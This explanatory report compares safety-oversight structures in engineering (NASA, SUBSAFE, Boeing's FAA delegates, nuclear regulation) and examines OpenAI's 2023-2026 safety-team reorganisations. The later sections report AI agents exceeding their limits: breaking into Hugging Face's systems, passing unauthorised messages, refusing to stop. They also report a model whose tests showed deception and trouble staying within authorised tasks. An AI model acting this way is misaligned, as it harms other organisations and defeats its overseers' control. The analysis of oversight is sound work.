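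Before a shuttle launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both put on record that they opposed launching because foam could still break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew safely, but this is little evidence that he was right, since even a flight with a one-in-a-hundred risk of disaster would usually succeed. Unlike the engineers' concerns during Columbia's last flight in 2003, though, the objections and the reasons for them reached the person making the decision.

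### SUBSAFE

The Columbia board took much of its thinking from the Navy, including Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, a separate submarine safety programme. The Navy created SUBSAFE after the submarine Thresher sank on a deep test dive in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office set SUBSAFE's technical requirements, described the loss to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003).

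The exact cause of Thresher's sinking is unknown, but the Navy believes that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, and that spray caused short circuits that shut down the reactor. Ice probably blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface. At Thresher's last overhaul, the shipyard had used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of about 3,000 such joints, but only where testing would not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of the tested joints were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 were substandard in all. Despite this result, the Navy limited further testing to what the schedule allowed.

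SUBSAFE has a narrow purpose: to keep water out of the submarine and make sure it can get back to the surface. Other programmes look after fire, weapons and the reactor. Three parts of the Navy's headquarters share the work, and each is organisationally independent:

- Programme managers build and maintain the submarines and are responsible for cost and schedule. They must meet the safety requirements and cannot change them.
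- The technical authority sets those requirements and decides on exceptions. Its experts hold a formal warrant for their own subject and are accountable for their decisions.
- The safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does work under it.

Under SUBSAFE, a submarine's programme manager presents the case for certification to a senior officer before sea trials. The other two parties must attend and agree, and any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. Aghion and Tirole's work suggested that dividing the power to intervene weakens it when everyone must agree to stop, but SUBSAFE requires everyone to agree to proceed.

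#### Evidence and audits

The Navy bases certification on what it calls objective quality evidence, which includes weld records, pressure tests and approved exceptions. Workers sign to confirm that they did the work as required. If a record is missing, the Navy has no basis for certifying the work, even if it was done well. The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. Workers who later open a certified system must document what they did and show that they restored it.

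One kind of SUBSAFE audit samples the records and equipment of a single submarine. Another examines how organisations work, including contractors, shipyards and the headquarters that runs SUBSAFE. The second kind resembles internal audit, but the safety office can also delay a submarine.

SUBSAFE's forms are useful because a weld has a written standard and an inspector can test it. An AI company could easily copy this system badly by requiring a signed form for every training run without a similar standard and test to show whether the run was safe.

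#### What the record shows

Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. In the 40 years after the SUBSAFE programme began, the Navy lost one, Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, wrote that the Navy lost no certified submarine in SUBSAFE's first 50 years.

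Sullivan's comparison overstates the improvement. He excluded Scorpion partly because SUBSAFE would probably not have prevented its loss, but the 16 earlier losses he counted included every kind of noncombat accident, and many involved primitive boats. Between the Second World War and Thresher, the Navy lost two other submarines at sea, one after battery explosions and one in a collision. Better pipe joints would not have prevented either loss. Counting Thresher, that is about one loss every six years. At that rate, the Navy would have expected about six more losses between 1968 and 2003, so luck is a poor explanation for having none. But the Navy also changed its submarines, training and navigation over this period, and without a comparable fleet that lacked SUBSAFE, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the program.

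It is hard to credit SUBSAFE's safety record to the three-way division of power, because the Navy set up the independent safety and quality office only in 1985, when the program was already 22 years old. Reviews around that time found complacency after years of success, and people had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The fleet lost no certified submarine during this lapse. An accident record can therefore stay clean for years after discipline has weakened, which is a good reason to audit the work as well as count accidents.

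### Boeing's delegated reviewers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it. For more than 50 years, it has let some of the manufacturer's employees do part of this work. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examined how this arrangement worked at Boeing. Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new software system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

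The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as its representatives, and they dealt directly with an FAA contact. One former Boeing engineer recalled that the representatives knew they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would. A programme that the FAA set up in 2005 let Boeing appoint and manage the representatives itself, which put Boeing's managers and advisers between them and the FAA's specialists. This saved the FAA time but made it harder for representatives to talk informally with the specialists about a worrying design.

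About 1,500 Boeing employees acted on the FAA's behalf, and the office overseeing them had 42 to 45 staff, about two dozen of them engineers. The FAA had meant to delegate the review of well-understood designs and keep new or critical ones for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, including MCAS.

#### Pressure on the representatives

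Boeing surveyed its representatives that same month, and more than 520 replied. Thirty-nine per cent thought they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of those said it had happened more than once. Twenty-nine per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Respondents blamed the pressure on heavy workloads, schedules and confusion about serving both Boeing and the FAA.

If the unit already had about 1,500 people, only about a third of them answered, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to reply. The survey also measured perceived pressure, not whether decisions were wrong. Boeing's chief executive preferred to cite another result, that 97 per cent understood how to report pressure, but knowing the procedure does not help someone who is afraid to use it.

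#### What the FAA did not hear

The committee's staff found four cases in which representatives knew something about the 737 MAX that might have mattered to the FAA.

| When | What representatives knew | Why the FAA did not get the full picture |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing feared that calling MCAS a new function would bring more certification work and pilot training | A representative approved describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system |
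| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly, and a test pilot had struggled to counter it | Boeing made small changes and decided that the design broke no requirement |
| 2015–2018 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, and judged the result catastrophic | No rule specifically required anyone to report it |
| 2017 | A warning that two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft | Boeing kept delivering them without telling the FAA or its customers |

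Boeing disputes the first case. Its lawyer wrote that the team had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS, but according to the same record, Boeing would describe it differently to outsiders. The other cases are harder to dispute. In two of them, the representatives seem to have asked whether Boeing had met the written requirements, when it would have been more useful to ask whether the FAA would want to know.

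The FAA's own staff also failed to share information. Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 to make it more powerful and did not tell the FAA office overseeing Boeing. FAA test pilots in another office knew because the change affected flights they took part in, but they did not pass the information on. OpenAI's teams similarly failed to share what they knew about the agents' message board.

The FAA's reviewers also faced pressure, even though they were government employees. The committee found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in favour of Boeing. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". In an FAA survey, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, although only a quarter of the wider safety organisation replied.

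One party's congressional staff wrote this, but other investigators reached similar conclusions. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough. The case against all delegation is weaker, because US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when the FAA delegated heavily.

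#### The reforms

In 2020, Congress passed a certification reform act that required the FAA to approve the representatives manufacturers choose and prohibited interference with the representatives' work. Boeing later paid $1.21 million, a very small amount for a company of its size, to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure. HSToday reported that the new law would allow larger penalties.

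The act also called for an expert panel, which published FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* in 2024. According to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*, Boeing had restructured the unit, which reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish a representative through salary and the ranking that decides whom Boeing furloughs first. Some representatives told the panel that managers had treated them differently or reassigned them, according to CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024). The unit was also losing experienced people.

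In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX in 2019. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume some of this work in alternating weeks to free FAA inspectors for other checks. The FAA did not have enough people to review everything directly, so it had to choose where its inspectors were most useful.

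### The Atomic Energy Commission

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and protecting the public from it. In 1961 the commission gave its regulators their own director, who reported directly to the commissioners, but the commissioners were still responsible for promoting the industry.

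Critics of the Atomic Energy Commission gained ground in the early 1970s. The commission held long public hearings on emergency cooling for reactors, and experts from its own laboratories doubted that its standards were adequate. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission, moving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The break-up addressed the conflict of interest between developing and regulating reactors, but Congress also wanted a single agency for energy research after the 1973 oil embargo.

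The regulator no longer had a duty to promote reactors, but it did not immediately become strict. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived the break-up. In late 2001 the regulator let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run several weeks past the date by which it had wanted an inspection. Workers who inspected the reactor in early 2002 found that acid had eaten a large cavity into its steel lid. The regulator's own inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay partly to save the plant's owner money.

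The opposite complaint, that the regulator is too cautious, has since become more influential. According to an executive order of May 2025, the government authorised the construction of 133 completed reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two reactors authorised since then had entered commercial operation. The order required the regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The critics' argument is plausible, because a separate safety agency takes the blame for an accident but gets no credit for the electricity from a reactor it approves, so it has little incentive to avoid refusals and delays.

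The reactor count is poor evidence for that argument. Orders for new plants collapsed in the 1970s as electricity demand grew more slowly, interest rates rose and construction went far over budget. Utilities also cancelled many reactors they already had permission to build. A separate regulator may have added to the cost and delay, but the count can't show how much, because it also reflects decisions by utilities and others.

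### What independence secured and what it cost

| Arrangement | What independence secured | Expertise | Access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA after 2006 | Objections that can reach the administrator | Reviewers know the hardware | Good, through daily work with the programme | Work can sometimes continue during a dispute |
| SUBSAFE | Nobody responsible for the schedule can waive a requirement | The Navy must train and keep its own specialists | Signed records, inspections and audits | A missing record can hold up certification |
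| Boeing's representatives | Little, since Boeing decided their pay | High | Excellent for the representatives, much poorer for the FAA | Fast, which was part of the purpose |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No duty to promote reactors | It must build its own, apart from the industry | Inspectors, and whatever applicants submit | Often slow |

Boeing's representatives had the access and skill to review its work, but their careers depended on the company. The FAA's staff didn't work for Boeing, but there were too few of them to keep up. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's safety staff had little independence or analytical capacity of their own, because the shuttle programme funded them and did most of the analysis.

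Independent reviewers can have expertise if somebody pays for it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation with its own laboratories and about 2,200 technical staff that checks the US Air Force's rockets before launch. It follows a launch from the first design requirements to the analysis afterwards. The board credited it with helping to hold failures to 2.9 per cent of launches, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. The figures came from the corporation's own briefing, and the two groups flew different rockets for different customers, so its reviews may explain only part of the gap. An AI company's equivalent would be a second team of able researchers with their own computing time, which few companies would willingly pay for.

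Keeping such a team is also difficult. By 2003 the Navy had recently hired more than 1,000 engineers, for a net gain of only 300. Sullivan still worried about whether the Navy could properly oversee submarine construction.

### Reviewing something new

The Navy, Boeing and the nuclear industry mostly review designs that resemble earlier ones. Engineers know roughly how welds fail and have agreed on how to test them. Two of the worst failures here involved situations that existing knowledge didn't cover. MCAS was new, and both Boeing and the FAA misjudged how pilots would react to it. Engineers assessing damage to Columbia used a debris model on a piece of foam about 400 times larger than anything the model was designed for. The Columbia board also criticised NASA for treating the shuttle as operational when it was still developmental.

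AI research runs into this problem far more often. OpenAI's long-running model broke its limits in ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed. If the eight researchers' model starts writing its own scoring programs, a reviewer may have no accepted way to test whether those programs can be trusted. An independent technical authority would then have no requirement to enforce, and a demand for signed evidence would produce paperwork about the wrong things.

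The Navy asks SUBSAFE to certify only that a submarine will keep water out and can surface. A reviewer could similarly begin by checking whether the eight researchers' model can reach other computers and whether staff can stop it quickly. People can write standards for both checks and test the safeguards before a run, without knowing what the model will learn. The FAA's original rule for delegation would then be a sensible way to divide the rest of the review, with researchers checking the familiar parts of their work and independent reviewers examining anything new.

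Somebody has to invent the tests for the new parts. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board had engineers fire a piece of foam at a shuttle wing panel, and the foam knocked a hole about 40 centimetres across. NASA's safety staff had never had the authority to order that test. Reviewers at an AI company would need the computing time and skill to run such experiments themselves, or they would have to rely on tests designed by the eight researchers.

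## OpenAI's changes to its safety teams, 2023 to 2026

Over three years, OpenAI set up safety teams apart from its other research, dissolved some of them, spread their work across departments and, in July 2026, put safety and research under one vice-president. The public record of these changes is fuller than for any other AI company's reorganisations. But much of it comes from leaked memos, resignations and anonymous staff, so departures are much better documented than what reviewers refused to approve.

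### Five teams

OpenAI rarely publishes reporting lines, so for the three teams that no longer exist the table gives only their leaders.

| Team | Task | Leaders and reporting line | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superalignment** (2023 to May 2024) | Research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike | Both leaders left, and OpenAI moved the work into other research teams |
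| **AGI Readiness** (until October 2024) | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Miles Brundage | Brundage resigned, and other departments absorbed the team |
| **Mission Alignment** (September 2024 to early 2026) | Promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Joshua Achiam | Its seven staff moved to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026 |
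| **Preparedness** (from late 2023) | Measuring catastrophic risks, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and planning protections | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and later Dylan Scandinaro. Subject leaders now report to Saachi Jain | By August 2026 separate leaders covered each subject. OpenAI denies disbanding the team |
| **Safety Systems** (still running) | Training models to behave safely and testing them for dangerous abilities | Lilian Weng, then Johannes Heidecke, then Jain, who reports through Mia Glaese to Mark Chen | OpenAI merged safety with research under Glaese in July 2026 |

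The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) counts Preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. This is some evidence about OpenAI's priorities but weaker evidence about safety review, because Superalignment did long-term research and AGI Readiness gave advice. Only Preparedness and Safety Systems regularly judged whether a particular model was dangerous, so their histories are the most relevant to whether reviewers should be independent.

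The Superalignment team shows how little a separate team may control. In *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI planned to give the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. That amount was fixed, so the team's share would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. According to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, Fortune found that the team never received even that amount. In May 2024 Aaronson, a member of the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting it up and merging it into other teams.

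Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes Mission Alignment as seven people whose job was to promote the company's mission. It is a stretch to call the team the successor to Superalignment, as some journalists do, even though OpenAI described its goal as AI that is "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Transferring the team's members probably changed very little about how OpenAI tested its models.

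Preparedness had already lost two leaders before 2026. OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024 without announcing it. His successor, Candela, left the post around March 2025 to become, in his words, an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the company had consolidated its governance under the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI later hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, who held the job for about five months.

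People also left without any reorganisation. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August 2024. He thought those who left were "individually giving up" rather than acting together. Brundage wrote when he resigned that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

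### The July 2026 merger

On 10 July 2026, Maxwell Zeff reported in WIRED that OpenAI had brought its safety and research teams together. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice-president of research and head of alignment (the work of making models behave as intended), became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. According to the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, Glaese herself reports to Chen.

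Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024, told staff that week that he was leaving. His departure followed the reorganisation, but Zeff did not report that he left because of it. Gizmodo mocked how often OpenAI loses its safety leaders but acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

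Chen gave two reasons for the change. OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also wanted safety staff to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

A shared vice-president could help with both. If a reviewer worries about a training run, Glaese can speak to the researchers without first persuading another department. But merging the teams does not give reviewers more time. A three-week safety test would take up about an eighth of a six-month release cycle and half of a six-week one.

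Safety testing was also under time pressure before the merger. In April 2025, Obsolete cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's practices were still rigorous and that such descriptions were not very fair.

The merger made Safety Systems less independent in one clear respect. If the eight researchers worked for Glaese, they and their reviewer would be under the same vice-president and, above her, the same chief research officer, whose job is to produce better models. The size of the loss is harder to judge because Heidecke's reporting line before July is unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls this the second time in less than two years that the company had put safety under a research lead, so the old arrangement may not have been very independent either.

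### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Others repeated the story, including Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. On 18 August a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

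The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Senior staff within existing teams are responsible for separate kinds of risk, and Scandinaro no longer runs Preparedness but stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The accounts disagree mainly about whether people who cover different subjects and share a boss still count as a team. OpenAI had already described the preparedness work as spread over several teams in April 2025, so the division may have been less abrupt than "disbanded" suggests.

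The denial made an important correction to The Next Web's original article, which complained that no single team now had a complete view and that OpenAI had not named the people responsible. If all the subject leaders report to Jain, she can at least compare their findings.

She may have to, because some dangers do not fit one subject. Suppose the eight researchers' model becomes fairly good at finding security flaws and at improving its own training. The cybersecurity leader might judge the first ability below the company's threshold, and the self-improvement leader might say the same about the second. Both would be right, but a model that can improve its own hacking may be more dangerous than either leader judged it to be. The Hugging Face break-in also depended on agents passing messages that nobody had authorised, which does not obviously belong to any of the three subjects. OpenAI has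 not said who looks for such combinations.

Preparedness could measure a danger and argue about it, but OpenAI's framework left the decision to the company's leadership, so the reorganisation did not take away a veto. The Next Web overstated the team's authority when it wrote that, under the old structure, a named team "owned that call" if a model reached a critical threshold.

A recognisable team still has some value to outsiders, because they know whom to question. On 25 July, Fortune (2026) asked experts whether the Hugging Face incident meant that OpenAI's models had reached the framework's Critical level. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if they had not, OpenAI had to explain much better how the threshold worked. Outsiders were asking how OpenAI interpreted its measurements of dangerous abilities only days before it reportedly reorganised the people who made them.

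### The argument for merging

Chen's reasoning has supporters outside OpenAI, though the clearest statement of it came two years before his memo. When OpenAI moved Superalignment's researchers into its wider research department in 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping them separate might have been a mistake. One problem was that separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Researchers who see safety staff as outsiders may tell them less, and safety staff who rarely train large models may ask for things that cannot be done.

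The Next Web adds that a company can end up filing warnings with a central risk team without acting on them. Assessors who work beside the engineers can get faults fixed while the model is still in training.

Two anonymous former employees have described how poorly the older structure could work. One told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were "very siloed" even for people working at OpenAI. This person could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was responsible. The other, a former senior employee, said that at one point Mądry was the only person in a safety role with any real power. These are only two accounts, and staff who leave unhappy may be more likely to talk to reporters. But the accounts are consistent with what happened in May 2026, when a warning about the agents' message board never reached the leaders who needed it.

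That missed warning is the best evidence for Chen's diagnosis. The company had a coordination problem with serious consequences. In its account of the incident, OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many training runs, and a safety team closer to the researchers might have noticed that the hacking tests had none. An independent reviewer with a list of every planned test might have noticed too, so the episode does not favour merging over other ways of sharing information.

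### The critics

Jan Leike wrote when he left OpenAI in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2025) reported that he had been disagreeing with the company's leadership. He repeated the complaint about shiny products when the Financial Times wrote about Preparedness in 2026.

Leike doubted that safety could win when it competed with products for resources and attention. Opponents of the merger can cite him, but his experience complicates their case because he first made this complaint when his own team was separate. The team had its own leaders and a public promise of computing power, but it did not get the promised computing power. Safety can lose to products whether a company merges its safety team or keeps it separate.

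The Next Web reports a narrower objection, that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. Such a team is less independent because a reviewer who blocks one of Glaese's models makes trouble for the person who oversees the reviewer's department. But the effect depends on how Glaese and Chen treat such reviewers, and there is very little public information about this.

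David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and explained his reasons in The Atlantic. He had helped build the safety system he criticised. He led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* adds that he oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework.

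Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces long passages of Robinson's essay. His main complaint was that OpenAI works by trial and error, looking for problems as they arise and then improving its protections. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as models become more capable. OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion after its long-running model broke its limits during internal use. It wrote that the experience had reinforced the value of iterative deployment, its name for releasing models step by step and learning from the results.

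Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy" and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. If two safety reviews each miss one dangerous fault in ten, and do so for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same fault about once in a hundred. But if they use the same tests, logs and assumptions, they may miss exactly the same faults, in which case the second review adds nothing.

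A merger can weaken redundancy by giving both reviews the same manager and deadline, but separate departments provide no redundancy if their reviewers rely on the same faulty test. Robinson wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but thought that the company was sprinting from launch to launch without enough care. He doubted that it could correct this alone, and did not present separate reporting lines as the remedy. He concluded that much of the incentive for safety had to come from outside the company.

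OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. There was a recent example of this.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, five days before news of Robinson's resignation, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most advanced model. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and that alignment tests had found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

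The decision counts against the strongest version of the critics' view. Less than three months after the merger, the head of safety systems publicly supported a refusal to release a flagship model. Safety staff under a research vice-president evidently prevailed at least once, even though the company had good commercial reasons to release the model.

This case is weaker support for the claim that merged teams find problems earlier. OpenAI found the deception in a model that was apparently weeks from release, when an ordinary release gate would have caught it. Safety staff closely involved in training might have noticed it months earlier. They may have done so and tried to correct it, but OpenAI has not published a history of the training run that would show this.

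One refusal is also weak evidence of how often the merged teams refuse. Outsiders heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI stopped it. They would not hear about a model that passed review when it should have failed, unless it later caused visible harm. OpenAI had probably also paused staff access to its long-running model under the older structure, since it described that pause only ten days after the news of the merger.

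Robinson published his criticism after OpenAI shelved the model, and evidently did not think the shelving answered it. The decision even fits his description of the company. After the Hugging Face incident, in which agents would not give up on impossible tasks, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure and expanded its training on when to stop. Two months later it held back the model because it was too persistent. OpenAI had learned from a failure, as it says it does, but only after that failure had compromised another company's servers.

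### Too many changes at once

No one can observe what OpenAI would have been like in the autumn of 2026 without the merger. The only way to estimate the merger's effect is to compare the company then with the company before July, and much else changed in between.

| 2026 | Safety teams and staff | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| Early July | News of the merger. Heidecke and Achiam announce that they are leaving | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and resumes its hacking tests |
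| Mid-July | Glaese takes over the merged teams | Agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI admits its part |
| Late July | Preparedness work divided by subject, according to the Financial Times | Outside experts ask whether OpenAI has passed its own limits |
| August | OpenAI moves staff to safety and security | Possible critical hacking ability in Astra, a pause in training, and more executives leave |
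| September | Jain announces the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra | AI executives meet President Trump the next day |
| October | Robinson's essay appears | OpenAI publishes more cases of misbehaving agents |

The break-in began one day after WIRED reported the merger. The new structure could hardly have prevented it, and the main warnings came under the old one, so it would be unfair to blame the merger. The merger also doesn't deserve credit for all the caution that followed, since an attack on another company would probably have made OpenAI more careful under any structure.

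After the incident, OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety during the August pause in training, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI said it was also writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve its restart. If the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra were better than earlier ones, the added resources and new rules could explain the improvement as well as Glaese's new title could.

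Government pressure was growing too. By July, forty-two state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over matters including advertising and user data, and House Democrats had demanded answers about rogue agents after the break-in. OpenAI announced the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI industry leaders met Trump at the White House, where they signed a non-binding pledge to add safety controls. Releasing a model with known alignment problems that week would have been unusually embarrassing, but there is no evidence that OpenAI timed the decision for the meeting or changed a test result.

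The planned sale of shares could make OpenAI either less or more cautious about safety. The company had confidentially filed for a listing, and Sam Altman had told staff to drop what he called side quests and concentrate on ChatGPT. A company preparing to sell shares wants to look efficient, which may explain why OpenAI streamlined its risk teams. Such a company also wants to avoid a scandal just before investors value it, which is a reason to hold back a model that might cause one.

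OpenAI's safety staff changed along with its structure. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists the departures of Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025. One of its sources, who was close to the remaining leadership and so might be expected to take this view, called the wider executive departures an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Jain may simply be stricter than Heidecke was, or find it easier to persuade Chen. If so, OpenAI could have had the same results by promoting her and keeping the departments separate.

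Some of these influences also affected one another. The incident increased the political pressure, and both may have affected how OpenAI prepared for its listing. A statistician might be able to separate their effects with data on hundreds of companies, but this case covers one company over about five months.

By early December no further change to the reporting lines had become public. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model it shelved. OpenAI said in its November account of managing frontier risk that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It had also brought in the outside assessors, who do not report to Chen or Glaese. They provide some of the redundancy that Robinson found missing, at least until their pilots end.

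OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers show that adequate safeguards are in place before they take models past agreed limits (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to the others. Under a shared rule, a company would lose less by refusing to go ahead, and Jain would then have an easier case to make to Glaese and Chen.
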